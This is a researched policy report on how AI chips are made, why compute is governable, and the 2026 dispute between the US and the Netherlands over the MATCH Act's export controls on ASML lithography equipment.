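# Democratic and multilateral oversight of advanced chip manufacturing

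## How AI chips are made, and what governing their manufacture could mean

AI chips are processors used in data centres to train and run large AI models. Training builds a model from large amounts of data, and running it means using the finished model, for instance to answer questions. Both require computing capacity, or "compute". The most capable AI chips depend on a handful of companies, most of them in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, each of which performs a step in the supply chain that almost no other company can. Such a step is called a chokepoint because whoever controls it can control the output of the whole chain.

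Governments already use these chokepoints. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is national control, in which one government decides alone under its own law. Researchers have proposed other arrangements, including plurilateral ones, in which a small, chosen group of states would agree on rules for chip factories and their suppliers. In a multilateral arrangement, many states would agree on the rules, and membership would be open in principle. Some proposals add public accountability, meaning that decision-makers would have to explain their decisions to parliaments, courts, auditors or voters and accept correction from them. How much any of these arrangements could achieve depends on how the chips are made.

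### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300, a chip whose production rose steeply in 2025, can serve as the example. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip, and other companies manufacture it. Because AI chips differ greatly in power, a simple count is a poor measure of each company's share of the market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. On this measure, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 65.5 per cent of the compute that the five largest designers delivered in the last quarter of 2025. Google came second with about a fifth, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei shared the rest. All but Huawei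 are American, and those four companies together accounted for 97 per cent.

Nvidia's design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Lithography machines there use light to print the circuits on each wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

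The fab belongs to Taiwan's TSMC, which took 75 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. South Korea's Samsung took 6.4 per cent and China's SMIC 5. These figures cover all chips made to order. The market research firm IDC also counts companies that manufacture their own designs, and on that broader definition its analyst Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44 per cent for the year. The more relevant figure for AI chips is TSMC's share of fabrication on the most advanced processes, which Epoch AI estimates at about 90 per cent. But Samsung and the American company Intel both had products from the newest generation, the "2-nanometre" process, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

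AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a processor without fast memory would spend most of its time waiting for data. Manufacturers stack HBM in layers and place it right beside the processor. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix held 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (figures are rounded). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung only 15, so the same three firms can change rank quickly. Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, has a fourth large supplier, China's CXMT. It took 9 per cent of that market in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 38, SK Hynix with 29 and Micron with 21, as The Korea Times reported in *Samsung retains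 top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working unit. The industry long treated this step as an afterthought, but it is now a chokepoint of its own. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than a conventional package allows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as essentially TSMC's alone. According to Zeng, TSMC has raised its monthly capacity to 125,000 wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take roughly 80 to 85 per cent of the supply. It also shows that the bottleneck keeps changing. Packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and was so scarce that customers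 reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines. HBM now accounts for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, then mount the chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and the servers in racks. More firms can do this than any of the earlier steps, so assembly is a poor place to apply control. Ownership of the finished chips is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

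### Why compute is governable

Tim Hwang drew attention to the political importance of AI hardware in 2018, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the argument its standard form. The paper starts from the inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one user can employ at a time. Sastry and colleagues derive from this difference four properties that make compute a useful means of governing AI.

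Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, the size of one that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Buildings that can supply this much power are big, need permits and show up on satellite images, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or cut off a customer. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas engineering talent has no good unit of measurement. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, which strengthens the other three properties. New suppliers cannot quickly replace one that drops out, since equipment such as EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

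Controlling chips would not be justified if regulating how people use finished AI models were enough, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that it is. Running a single copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and thieves can run a stolen model where no regulator would look. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips in one or a few places, so hardware is the most practical place to intervene if the aim is to prevent a dangerous system from being built. They argue that a government could intervene there to learn who is building what, steer compute towards some uses or countries and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding compute.

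Their other selling point is how little of the chip industry such rules would touch. In 2022, by their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Phones, cars and games consoles could stay outside the system. The share has since grown to about 1 in 50,000, based on Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, which expects fewer than 20 million AI chips in 2026 and puts sales of all chips in 2025 at 1.05 trillion. (Deloitte's own figure of 0.2 per cent is an arithmetic error; its numbers give 0.002 per cent.) AI chips account for a much larger share of revenue. Gartner (2026) forecasts chip revenue of $1.6 trillion for the year, with 36.5 per cent of it from AI data centres, rising to 53 per cent by 2030. A control on AI chips would therefore leave nearly every chip buyer alone but affect a product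 that earns the industry much of its income, so companies and their home governments are likely to fight over the details.

A regulator who tracked every new AI chip but none of the existing ones would cover most of the world's AI compute after about two years, provided that growth continues at roughly its current pace. Chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the existing stock. By Epoch AI's estimate, buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the five largest designers had shipped about 4.5 million of those in the final quarter alone. AI chips last several years, and specialists dispute exactly how many, but the rate at which new ones arrive matters more.

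This argument may weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year to reach any given level of ability, and better chips make that compute cheaper. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a hundredth of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, required. Controls on large clusters would miss a dangerous model of that size. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any moment will still need the most compute, so controls can still reach those models, but they acknowledge that controls will become less effective for models behind the frontier.

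Koopmanschap and Barten studied where enforcement of an international AI agreement would fail first. They judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If the amount of compute that counts as dangerous keeps falling, they expect small hidden data centres to become impossible to find well before hidden chip factories become practical. They add that, in the worst case, governments could stop the production of new chips, since only a handful of factories would have to close. Their study considers only technical feasibility, not commercial or political obstacles.

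### Owning, inspecting or setting conditions

"Control" of chip manufacturing can mean three different things. The first is ownership of the plant, by one state or several jointly. An owner can appoint the managers, decide what the plant makes and for whom, and take the profit or loss. How much of this power a state has depends on the size of its holding and the votes attached to it. A minority shareholder may have less say over customers than an official who issues export licences.

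Under inspection and licensing, the plant stays privately owned, but the company may operate it only if it meets certain terms, and officials check that it does. For a fab, this could mean keeping a record of every AI chip it makes, which inspectors would compare with its equipment and its purchases of materials. Sastry and colleagues mention instruments on the production line and a search for undeclared purchases of materials as ways to detect "ghost chips" that a fab makes without recording them. A licence can also cap output. Because inspectors work inside the plant, officials can control chips before they are sold, but the company has to let outsiders near its trade secrets.

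Under conditions on sales, the government regulates who may buy chips and does not intervene in the factory. Export controls are the main example, but a government can also charge for permission to sell. In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, as Deloitte reports. In theory this is the weakest of the three approaches, because the authorities see a chip only when it changes hands and can easily lose track of it afterwards. Yet governments have used it most, and its effects can be large. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there, worth about $1.4 billion, in December of that year alone. New American restrictions then nearly closed the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI.

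Proposals for international agreements tend to rely on inspection and sales conditions. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track production, three would send inspectors into fabs and two would cap the number of chips fabs may make. Koopmanschap and Barten also list 11 kinds of policy for controlling new chips, and public ownership of fabs is not among them.

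### What "democratic" oversight can mean

Supporters of very different schemes describe them as democratic. In one sense, a scheme is democratic if a coalition of democracies runs it and keeps authoritarian governments out. Some critics of the American export controls have this sense in mind when they argue, as Sastry and colleagues report, that it would have been wiser to keep China dependent on supply chains dominated by democracies than to cut it off so early.

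Oversight can also be democratic in the sense that those who exercise it answer to citizens. Parliaments vote on the rules, courts can overturn decisions, and auditors publish what they find. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards of this type: public consultation before rules take effect, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general within the regulator, judicial review, and public reports on the regulator's activities. A single country can have all of these without consulting any other.

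Under the third sense, every affected country should have a voice. Because production is concentrated, a few governments can decide which other countries get compute at all, and Sastry and colleagues observe that the governments active in this field are mostly in the Global North. A hospital system in Kenya or a university in Brazil may depend on these decisions as much as a laboratory in California does, but Kenyans and Brazilians can't vote in American or Dutch elections.

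A proposal can easily be democratic in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea agreed confidentially on a list of countries that may not buy HBM, and that each put the list into force by ministerial order. Every member of the group would be a democracy, but no parliament would have voted on the list, no auditor could examine how the ministers drew it up, and the countries on it would have had no say. Opening the group to all states would give those countries a say, but it would also give votes to governments that are not accountable to an electorate. Anyone who calls a proposal democratic should therefore say which sense they mean.

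### The case for national control, and the case against it

There are good reasons to leave the oversight of chip manufacturing to one government. The technology changes fast, and outdated rules can catch harmless products or miss dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year. The United States issued its chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them by regulation a year later. A treaty with dozens of members could hardly keep that pace, and any member with a veto could delay a change for its own reasons.

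The need for secrecy is another reason to involve fewer governments. A regulator that knows where all the large clusters are and what runs on them holds information that competitors and foreign intelligence services want, and each additional government with access is another place from which it can leak. A single ministry is also easier to hold responsible than a body of 30 states, where each delegation can blame the others. If one ministry refuses a licence, the company knows whom to sue and the legislature knows whom to summon.

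Security is another argument for national control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, study how countries could check one another's promises, but they concede that cooperation may be unnecessary. If strong export controls and very strong protection against theft kept the American lead safe, the United States could regulate its leading developers without fearing that someone else would build the same systems abroad. They also point out that controls that concentrate compute in a few countries would make a later agreement simpler, because fewer governments would have to take part. On this view, national control is compatible with international oversight and may even make it easier to establish.

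The main difficulty is that no country has the whole supply chain. The designers are American, the EUV machines Dutch, the leading fabs Taiwanese and most of the memory Korean. One government can control the whole chain only by telling companies in other countries what they may sell. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. For South Korea and the Netherlands, such "national" control means that another country's officials make decisions about domestic firms, and those firms bear the cost. The sums are substantial, since TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia outside state ownership. Samsung was perhaps fortunate in its timing, because American demand for HBM rose so fast during 2025 that it absorbed nearly all the supply that Chinese buyers could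 no longer have. In a weaker market, Samsung would have found it harder to replace those sales.

Countries with no part in the supply chain have even less influence than allies that control a chokepoint, which can bargain because Washington needs their cooperation. A country that only buys chips has nothing comparable to offer, and if it loses access, it has no court or assembly in which to object. Defenders of national control can fairly answer that someone has to keep dangerous technology away from users who are in fact reckless, but this does not explain why the supplier alone should decide who is reckless.

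Control by one state also gives its rivals a reason to stop depending on it. China answered the American rules with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. The rules also made a chip industry without American technology more attractive to Beijing, which was already pursuing one before 2022. A fully separate supply chain would be very hard to build, but it would end the concentration that makes compute governable, both for the United States and for any future international body. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Scher and Thiergart limit their concession to the short term, and Sastry and colleagues expect the push towards separate supply chains to grow over the medium and long term. A government that is confident of staying ahead until the danger has passed has good reason to act alone, but one that expects rivals to catch up would do better to seek an agreement while the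 chokepoints still exist.

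## Export-control agreements and the dispute over ASML

The United States cannot control the chip supply chain alone, so it needs its allies either to adopt similar rules or to accept American ones. Western governments have faced this problem since the Cold War. The latest dispute is over ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and a bill in the US Congress that would limit what ASML may sell to China if the Dutch government does not impose the restrictions Congress wants.

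### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep arms and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, out of the Soviet bloc. CoCom was informal and not based on a treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, revised them periodically and coordinated their licensing, and each government applied the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse.

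CoCom membership was voluntary and decisions were joint, but the United States, its strongest member, put pressure on the others. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that let controlled technology through, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article that argues for a similar arrangement for chipmaking equipment. The threat was serious because Western Europe was still rebuilding with American money.

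CoCom dissolved after the Soviet Union fell, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They keep a common list of dual-use goods, which they can change only by consensus. Each government decides for itself whether to license the export of a listed item, and unlike CoCom members, Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales. The list is a minimum, so members may also restrict other goods, and the United States has done so extensively.

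CoCom's members had a common adversary that did not belong to the group. Wassenaar, which makes decisions unanimously, admitted Russia, and since 2022 Russia has vetoed updates to the control list, including controls on emerging technologies. This shows the risk of combining open membership with unanimous decisions. The other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own laws, a practice that specialists call "Wassenaar minus one". In September 2025 the European Commission did the same for the whole European Union when it updated the EU's control list with items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Most members can therefore still coordinate their controls, but they no longer set the rules through Wassenaar.

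### How Dutch controls followed American ones

The dispute over ASML began with EUV lithography. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that favours leaving such bargaining to the president, gives more detail. American officials could not simply forbid the sale, because the machine contained too little American technology for the US rules of the time to cover it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed.

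The American controls of October 2022 widened the dispute from one machine to the whole range of chipmaking equipment. They bound American toolmakers immediately, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell much of what the Americans no longer could. In 2023 the United States therefore agreed with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced immersion DUV machines out of China and to require licences for older models. Immersion machines, which ASML and Japan's Nikon make, print finer patterns than other DUV machines because they have a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

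Chinese chipmakers bought as many machines as they could before the new rules took effect. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to about 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Just Security blames the delay between the deal and the Dutch rules, and describes the older immersion models as effectively free of licensing until the Netherlands extended its controls to them in September 2024. That is probably an overstatement, because Washington must already have been licensing at least some of those sales. Amuse on X points out that ASML told shareholders that month that licensing for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, would pass from the American government to the Dutch.

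Chinese manufacturers kept buying after September 2024. According to IO+, they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. ASML reported that its DUV business in China was stronger in 2025 than it had expected. Much of this trade was legal because the Dutch government prefers to judge licence applications case by case rather than refuse them all. Eliminating the delay would have kept some machines out of China, but the larger disagreement between Washington and The Hague is about how many licences to refuse.

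Older machines matter because chipmakers can use them to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. In multi-patterning, engineers divide a dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them on the wafer one after another, with the lines of each falling between those already printed. Each additional exposure takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, so the method is slow and ruins more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, nevertheless uses it to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 without EUV.

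Servicing is the other gap American officials complain about. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. US rules bar the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so, even for equipment they can no longer sell there, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

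### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The bill would give the allies a deadline to adopt controls specified by Congress. If they missed the deadline, the bill would extend American law to their companies. Despite its name, it would not create a multilateral body.

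The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the Departments of Commerce and State 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and facilities to control. Meanwhile, they would negotiate with every "allied supplier country", meaning any friendly country that makes such equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. Each ally would have to require licences for selling or servicing the listed equipment anywhere in China, and refuse to grant them. It would also have to refuse licences to send almost any item with American technology to the named Chinese companies, or to service such items there.

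After 150 days the two departments would have to certify to Congress whether each ally had complied. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed and the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. If an ally still had not complied, the Commerce Department would impose the controls on that ally's exports itself. It could lift them once the ally's own rules had the same practical effect, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

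American officials could apply these rules to foreign machines because the bill covers any foreign product with more than zero per cent American content, and any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine would meet that definition. In 2019 Pompeo had to persuade the Dutch because the machines contained too few American parts for American rules to apply, but under MATCH a single American component would be enough.

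The Senate text covers all immersion DUV machines and several other kinds of tool, including those that make the vertical connections through stacked memory chips, which HBM requires. It also covers equipment that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient volume, with sufficient volume defined as 75 per cent of current demand from China and the other countries of concern. The text names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and extends the restrictions to their affiliates and joint ventures. An exemption from the countrywide ban for foreign-owned fabs already operating in China protects South Korean memory makers with plants there.

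The bill defines servicing broadly, covering repairs, installation, spare-part work, remote diagnosis, software updates, staff training and advice on good maintenance. The original version required a licence for all such work at the named companies' facilities and directed that applications be refused. A Dutch engineer who answered a technical question from SMIC by video call could therefore break American law.

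The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) resembles the Senate bill but would leave officials less discretion. In the House text as introduced, controls on an ally follow automatically unless officials certify that all the allies have complied. The Senate text requires officials to certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security. Officials who did not believe this could decline to certify it, and although they would miss the deadline, the bill does not specify that controls would then follow. The House version would expire after five years, while the Senate version has no end date.

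By mid-April, lawmakers had narrowed the House bill but kept its countrywide restriction on immersion machines, Freifeld reported for Reuters. They also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill later that month by 36 votes to 8.

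### The bill reaches the defence package

Supporters wanted to attach MATCH to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In August 2026 the White House still opposed this, Semafor reported. Attitudes in Congress hardened in the autumn after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to consent. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks. The package would also include two other bills. One would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require location tracking or a similar safeguard against smuggling.

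As of 5 December, MATCH was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill but had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House had signalled support for some of the chip measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. President Trump could still ask for changes, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

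European lobbying had won one concession, which would let companies such as ASML service restricted equipment in China with American permission. The original text already required a licence, so the change presumably removes the instruction to refuse every application. If so, the effect would depend on the administration in office, whose Commerce Department could leave ASML's service business in China largely intact or shut it down without another vote in Congress.

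This concession affects what may be the most powerful part of the bill. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. But without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

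### What ASML could lose

ASML (2026) reported net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, of which €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrading machines already in customers' fabs. Published figures for China's share differ because some cover total sales and others only machine sales. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts it at 29.1 per cent of total sales, or about €9.5 billion. According to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, the often-quoted 33 per cent is China's share of machine sales alone, or about €8.1 billion. The difference of some €1.4 billion is roughly what ASML earned from servicing and upgrades in China. It is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+ gives as the usual estimate of service revenue.

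A complete servicing ban could cost ASML much more than that. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. On 2025 figures, the lost revenue would be between €4.6 billion and €4.9 billion, more than three times the revenue from servicing. Dassen must also be counting machine sales that ASML would lose because few chipmakers would buy a lithography machine that its maker could not repair. The softened bill would cost less. JPMorgan analysts estimate that it would leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10 per cent below earlier forecasts, according to 观察者网's *荷兰罕见硬气* (2026), a Chinese news report.

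The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Servicing them will bring ASML revenue for years if the trade continues. But the company's dependence on China is already declining. It expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and demand for AI chips raised the share of EUV machines, which it cannot sell there, to 48 per cent of its machine sales in 2025. ASML made a net profit of €9.6 billion that year and ended it with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders. Losing a tenth of its revenue would hurt shareholders but not threaten the company's survival.

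The losses would extend beyond ASML. Its German suppliers Zeiss, which makes optics, and Trumpf, which makes lasers, would lose orders, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does. Buyers of ordinary chips could also pay more, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand production without new DUV machines. Sastry and colleagues recommend compute as a point of control partly because rules on AI chips affect so few products. Controls on DUV machines have less of this advantage, because the same machine can print AI processors and chips for washing machines.

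### Who should decide about a Dutch machine

The American sponsors defend the bill on grounds of security and fairness. Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead sponsor in the Senate, wants to cut China off from the equipment that helps it build its own chip industry, and he has refused to change the bill to protect European companies. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, complains that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around controls on particular companies. The rule on servicing supports the complaint about fairness, because ASML can send engineers to repair its equipment in a Chinese fab while Lam Research cannot do the same for its own equipment there.

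Dutch ministers do not dispute that some exports to China are dangerous. They already require licences for the more advanced machines and want to keep deciding on those themselves. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 4 December, after the bill had been softened, he again demanded that Congress withdraw it and said the Netherlands would otherwise have to find a way to stop it from taking effect. That day Jetten announced a letter to Congress. He said it was wrong in principle for Washington to be able to intervene in foreign companies (Omroep Brabant, *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*).

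American chip production also depends on ASML's machines, which gives the Netherlands leverage of its own. Jetten would not say whether he would use it, but he did not rule it out. France has offered support, and its trade minister said that all of the EU's instruments remained available. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was milder, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted this remark approvingly. Šefčovič also claimed that there was "no leakage" from European controls, which is true only in a narrow sense. The machines that SMIC now uses to make AI chips may have left the Netherlands legally, but the controls exist to prevent that use.

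Just Security argues that an ally that adopted the controls voluntarily would be exercising its sovereignty, because American jurisdiction would then be unnecessary. This is hard to reconcile with the bill that the article supports. An ally that knows the United States will impose the controls after 150 days can choose only whether to adopt them itself first. The Dutch could still influence the details, but they could not exempt a sale they judged harmless.

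MATCH would in some ways be more accountable than the rules it would replace. Elected legislators wrote it, officials would have to report to Congress on it every year, and no president could quietly relax the controls during trade talks with Beijing. But this accountability is only to Americans, and the other countries the bill affects have no say in it. The Dutch House of Representatives has no vote on the bill and could only write to its counterparts in Washington, although ASML pays its taxes and employs much of its staff in the Netherlands.

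Some American opponents object instead that the bill would limit the president's bargaining power. Amuse on X argues that a president negotiates best when he can offer an ally something in return, and that Congress would be deciding in advance which offers he may accept. Existing law directs the president to seek matching controls from allies "to the extent possible", and the Dutch did align their rules in 2024 without MATCH. Legislation would also lose some of the speed that is supposed to be an advantage of national control, because Commerce officials can revise a regulation within months but only Congress can amend an act. That speed is of little use to the bill's supporters if regulators choose not to act, and ChinaTalk notes that the Commerce Department revised its chip controls every year from 2022 but made no substantive update after December 2024.

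China's commerce ministry calls such bills an abuse of export controls and promises "necessary measures" in reply. Beijing already has regulations, adopted in April 2026, that allow it to forbid companies operating in China from obeying foreign laws it regards as unjustified. ASML could break Chinese law by refusing to repair a machine because of MATCH, but would break American law by repairing it without permission. Just Security expects the problem to disappear if the Netherlands adopts the controls as Dutch law. This seems optimistic, because China also protested against the Dutch controls of 2023. IO+ expects Beijing to retaliate by further restricting exports of raw materials to the United States and Europe.

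ASML argues that restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, which favors letting it keep selling, but it may still be right.

### Have the controls strengthened China's own industry?

ASML argues that a Chinese fab has little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine if it can buy a proven foreign one. If the foreign machine is unavailable, or might become so, the company argues, the fab has to help local suppliers improve, and its orders pay for their research.

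The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied less than 10 per cent of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools in 2021 and more than 25 per cent in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. It is hard to say how much of this growth the export controls caused, because Beijing was already paying for a domestic chip industry before October 2022 and foreign sales to China were booming for part of the same period. The fear of losing supplies probably played a part, but nobody can observe how fast the Chinese firms would have grown without it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, believes that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway. If he is right, selling to China earns ASML a few more years of revenue while better equipping the chipmakers that will later buy from its rivals.

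The Bernstein figure also combines many kinds of tool, and China has made much less progress in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), its best-known lithography company, has an immersion scanner, the SSA/800-10W, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any fab uses it in production. China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume manufacturing. Its most advanced chips are still made with older-generation Dutch and Japanese machines, seven years after the Netherlands stopped the EUV sale.

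SMIC has nevertheless done more with those machines than many people expected. The Ascend processors it makes for Huawei are central to China's AI industry. But industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, at only about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. At that rate SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips, and the repeated exposures keep each wafer in the lithography machines longer. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have. More machines would let SMIC make more chips of the current kind, which is a good argument for restricting sales if the aim is to limit China's total compute.

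Both sides can therefore find support in the evidence. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, and have probably also helped Chinese toolmakers win customers. The scarcity matters more to a government that cares most about the next few years, while one that wants the chokepoint to last for decades has more reason to worry about Chinese toolmakers' gains, especially because sales in China help fund the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead.

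A servicing ban could also help Chinese engineers learn to build lithography machines. If ASML withdrew, its machines would remain in China, and their owners would no longer have a reason to keep them intact for ASML's engineers. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous veteran of the lithography industry, predicts that the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography equipment. It could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. This is one person's forecast, and taking a machine apart does not teach anyone to make lenses as well as Zeiss does. Still, the choice between a ban and a licence depends partly on timing, because a ban would damage Chinese production most in its first years, while the benefits to Chinese engineers would come later.

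### Offering allies something in return

In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act alongside MATCH. STRIDE would require the State Department to work out shared objectives with allies and align export controls across the chip supply chain. It would cover more than MATCH, including design software, skilled staff and materials such as photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that record the pattern on a wafer. Fabs cannot run without photoresists, but American controls still largely omit them.

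Just Security regards STRIDE as the start of a "CoCom 2.0", in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would first agree on controls for chipmaking equipment and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. STRIDE would provide the incentives and MATCH the threat, much as the Battle Act did for the original CoCom. The comparison is fair regarding the threat, but CoCom's members decided together which items to control, whereas MATCH would set the most important controls before the new group had met. STRIDE would require American officials to consult the allies, but nothing in Just Security's account suggests that it would give them a vote.

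Taiwan has already accepted a bargain of this kind. Its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States gives it preferential trading terms and access to the American market, and in return Article 5.2 obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. Taiwan's officials would then enforce restrictions that match the American ones under Taiwanese law, against Taiwanese companies if necessary. For Washington this is better than applying American law from abroad, because Taiwan's customs officers and courts can reach firms and documents that American officials cannot.

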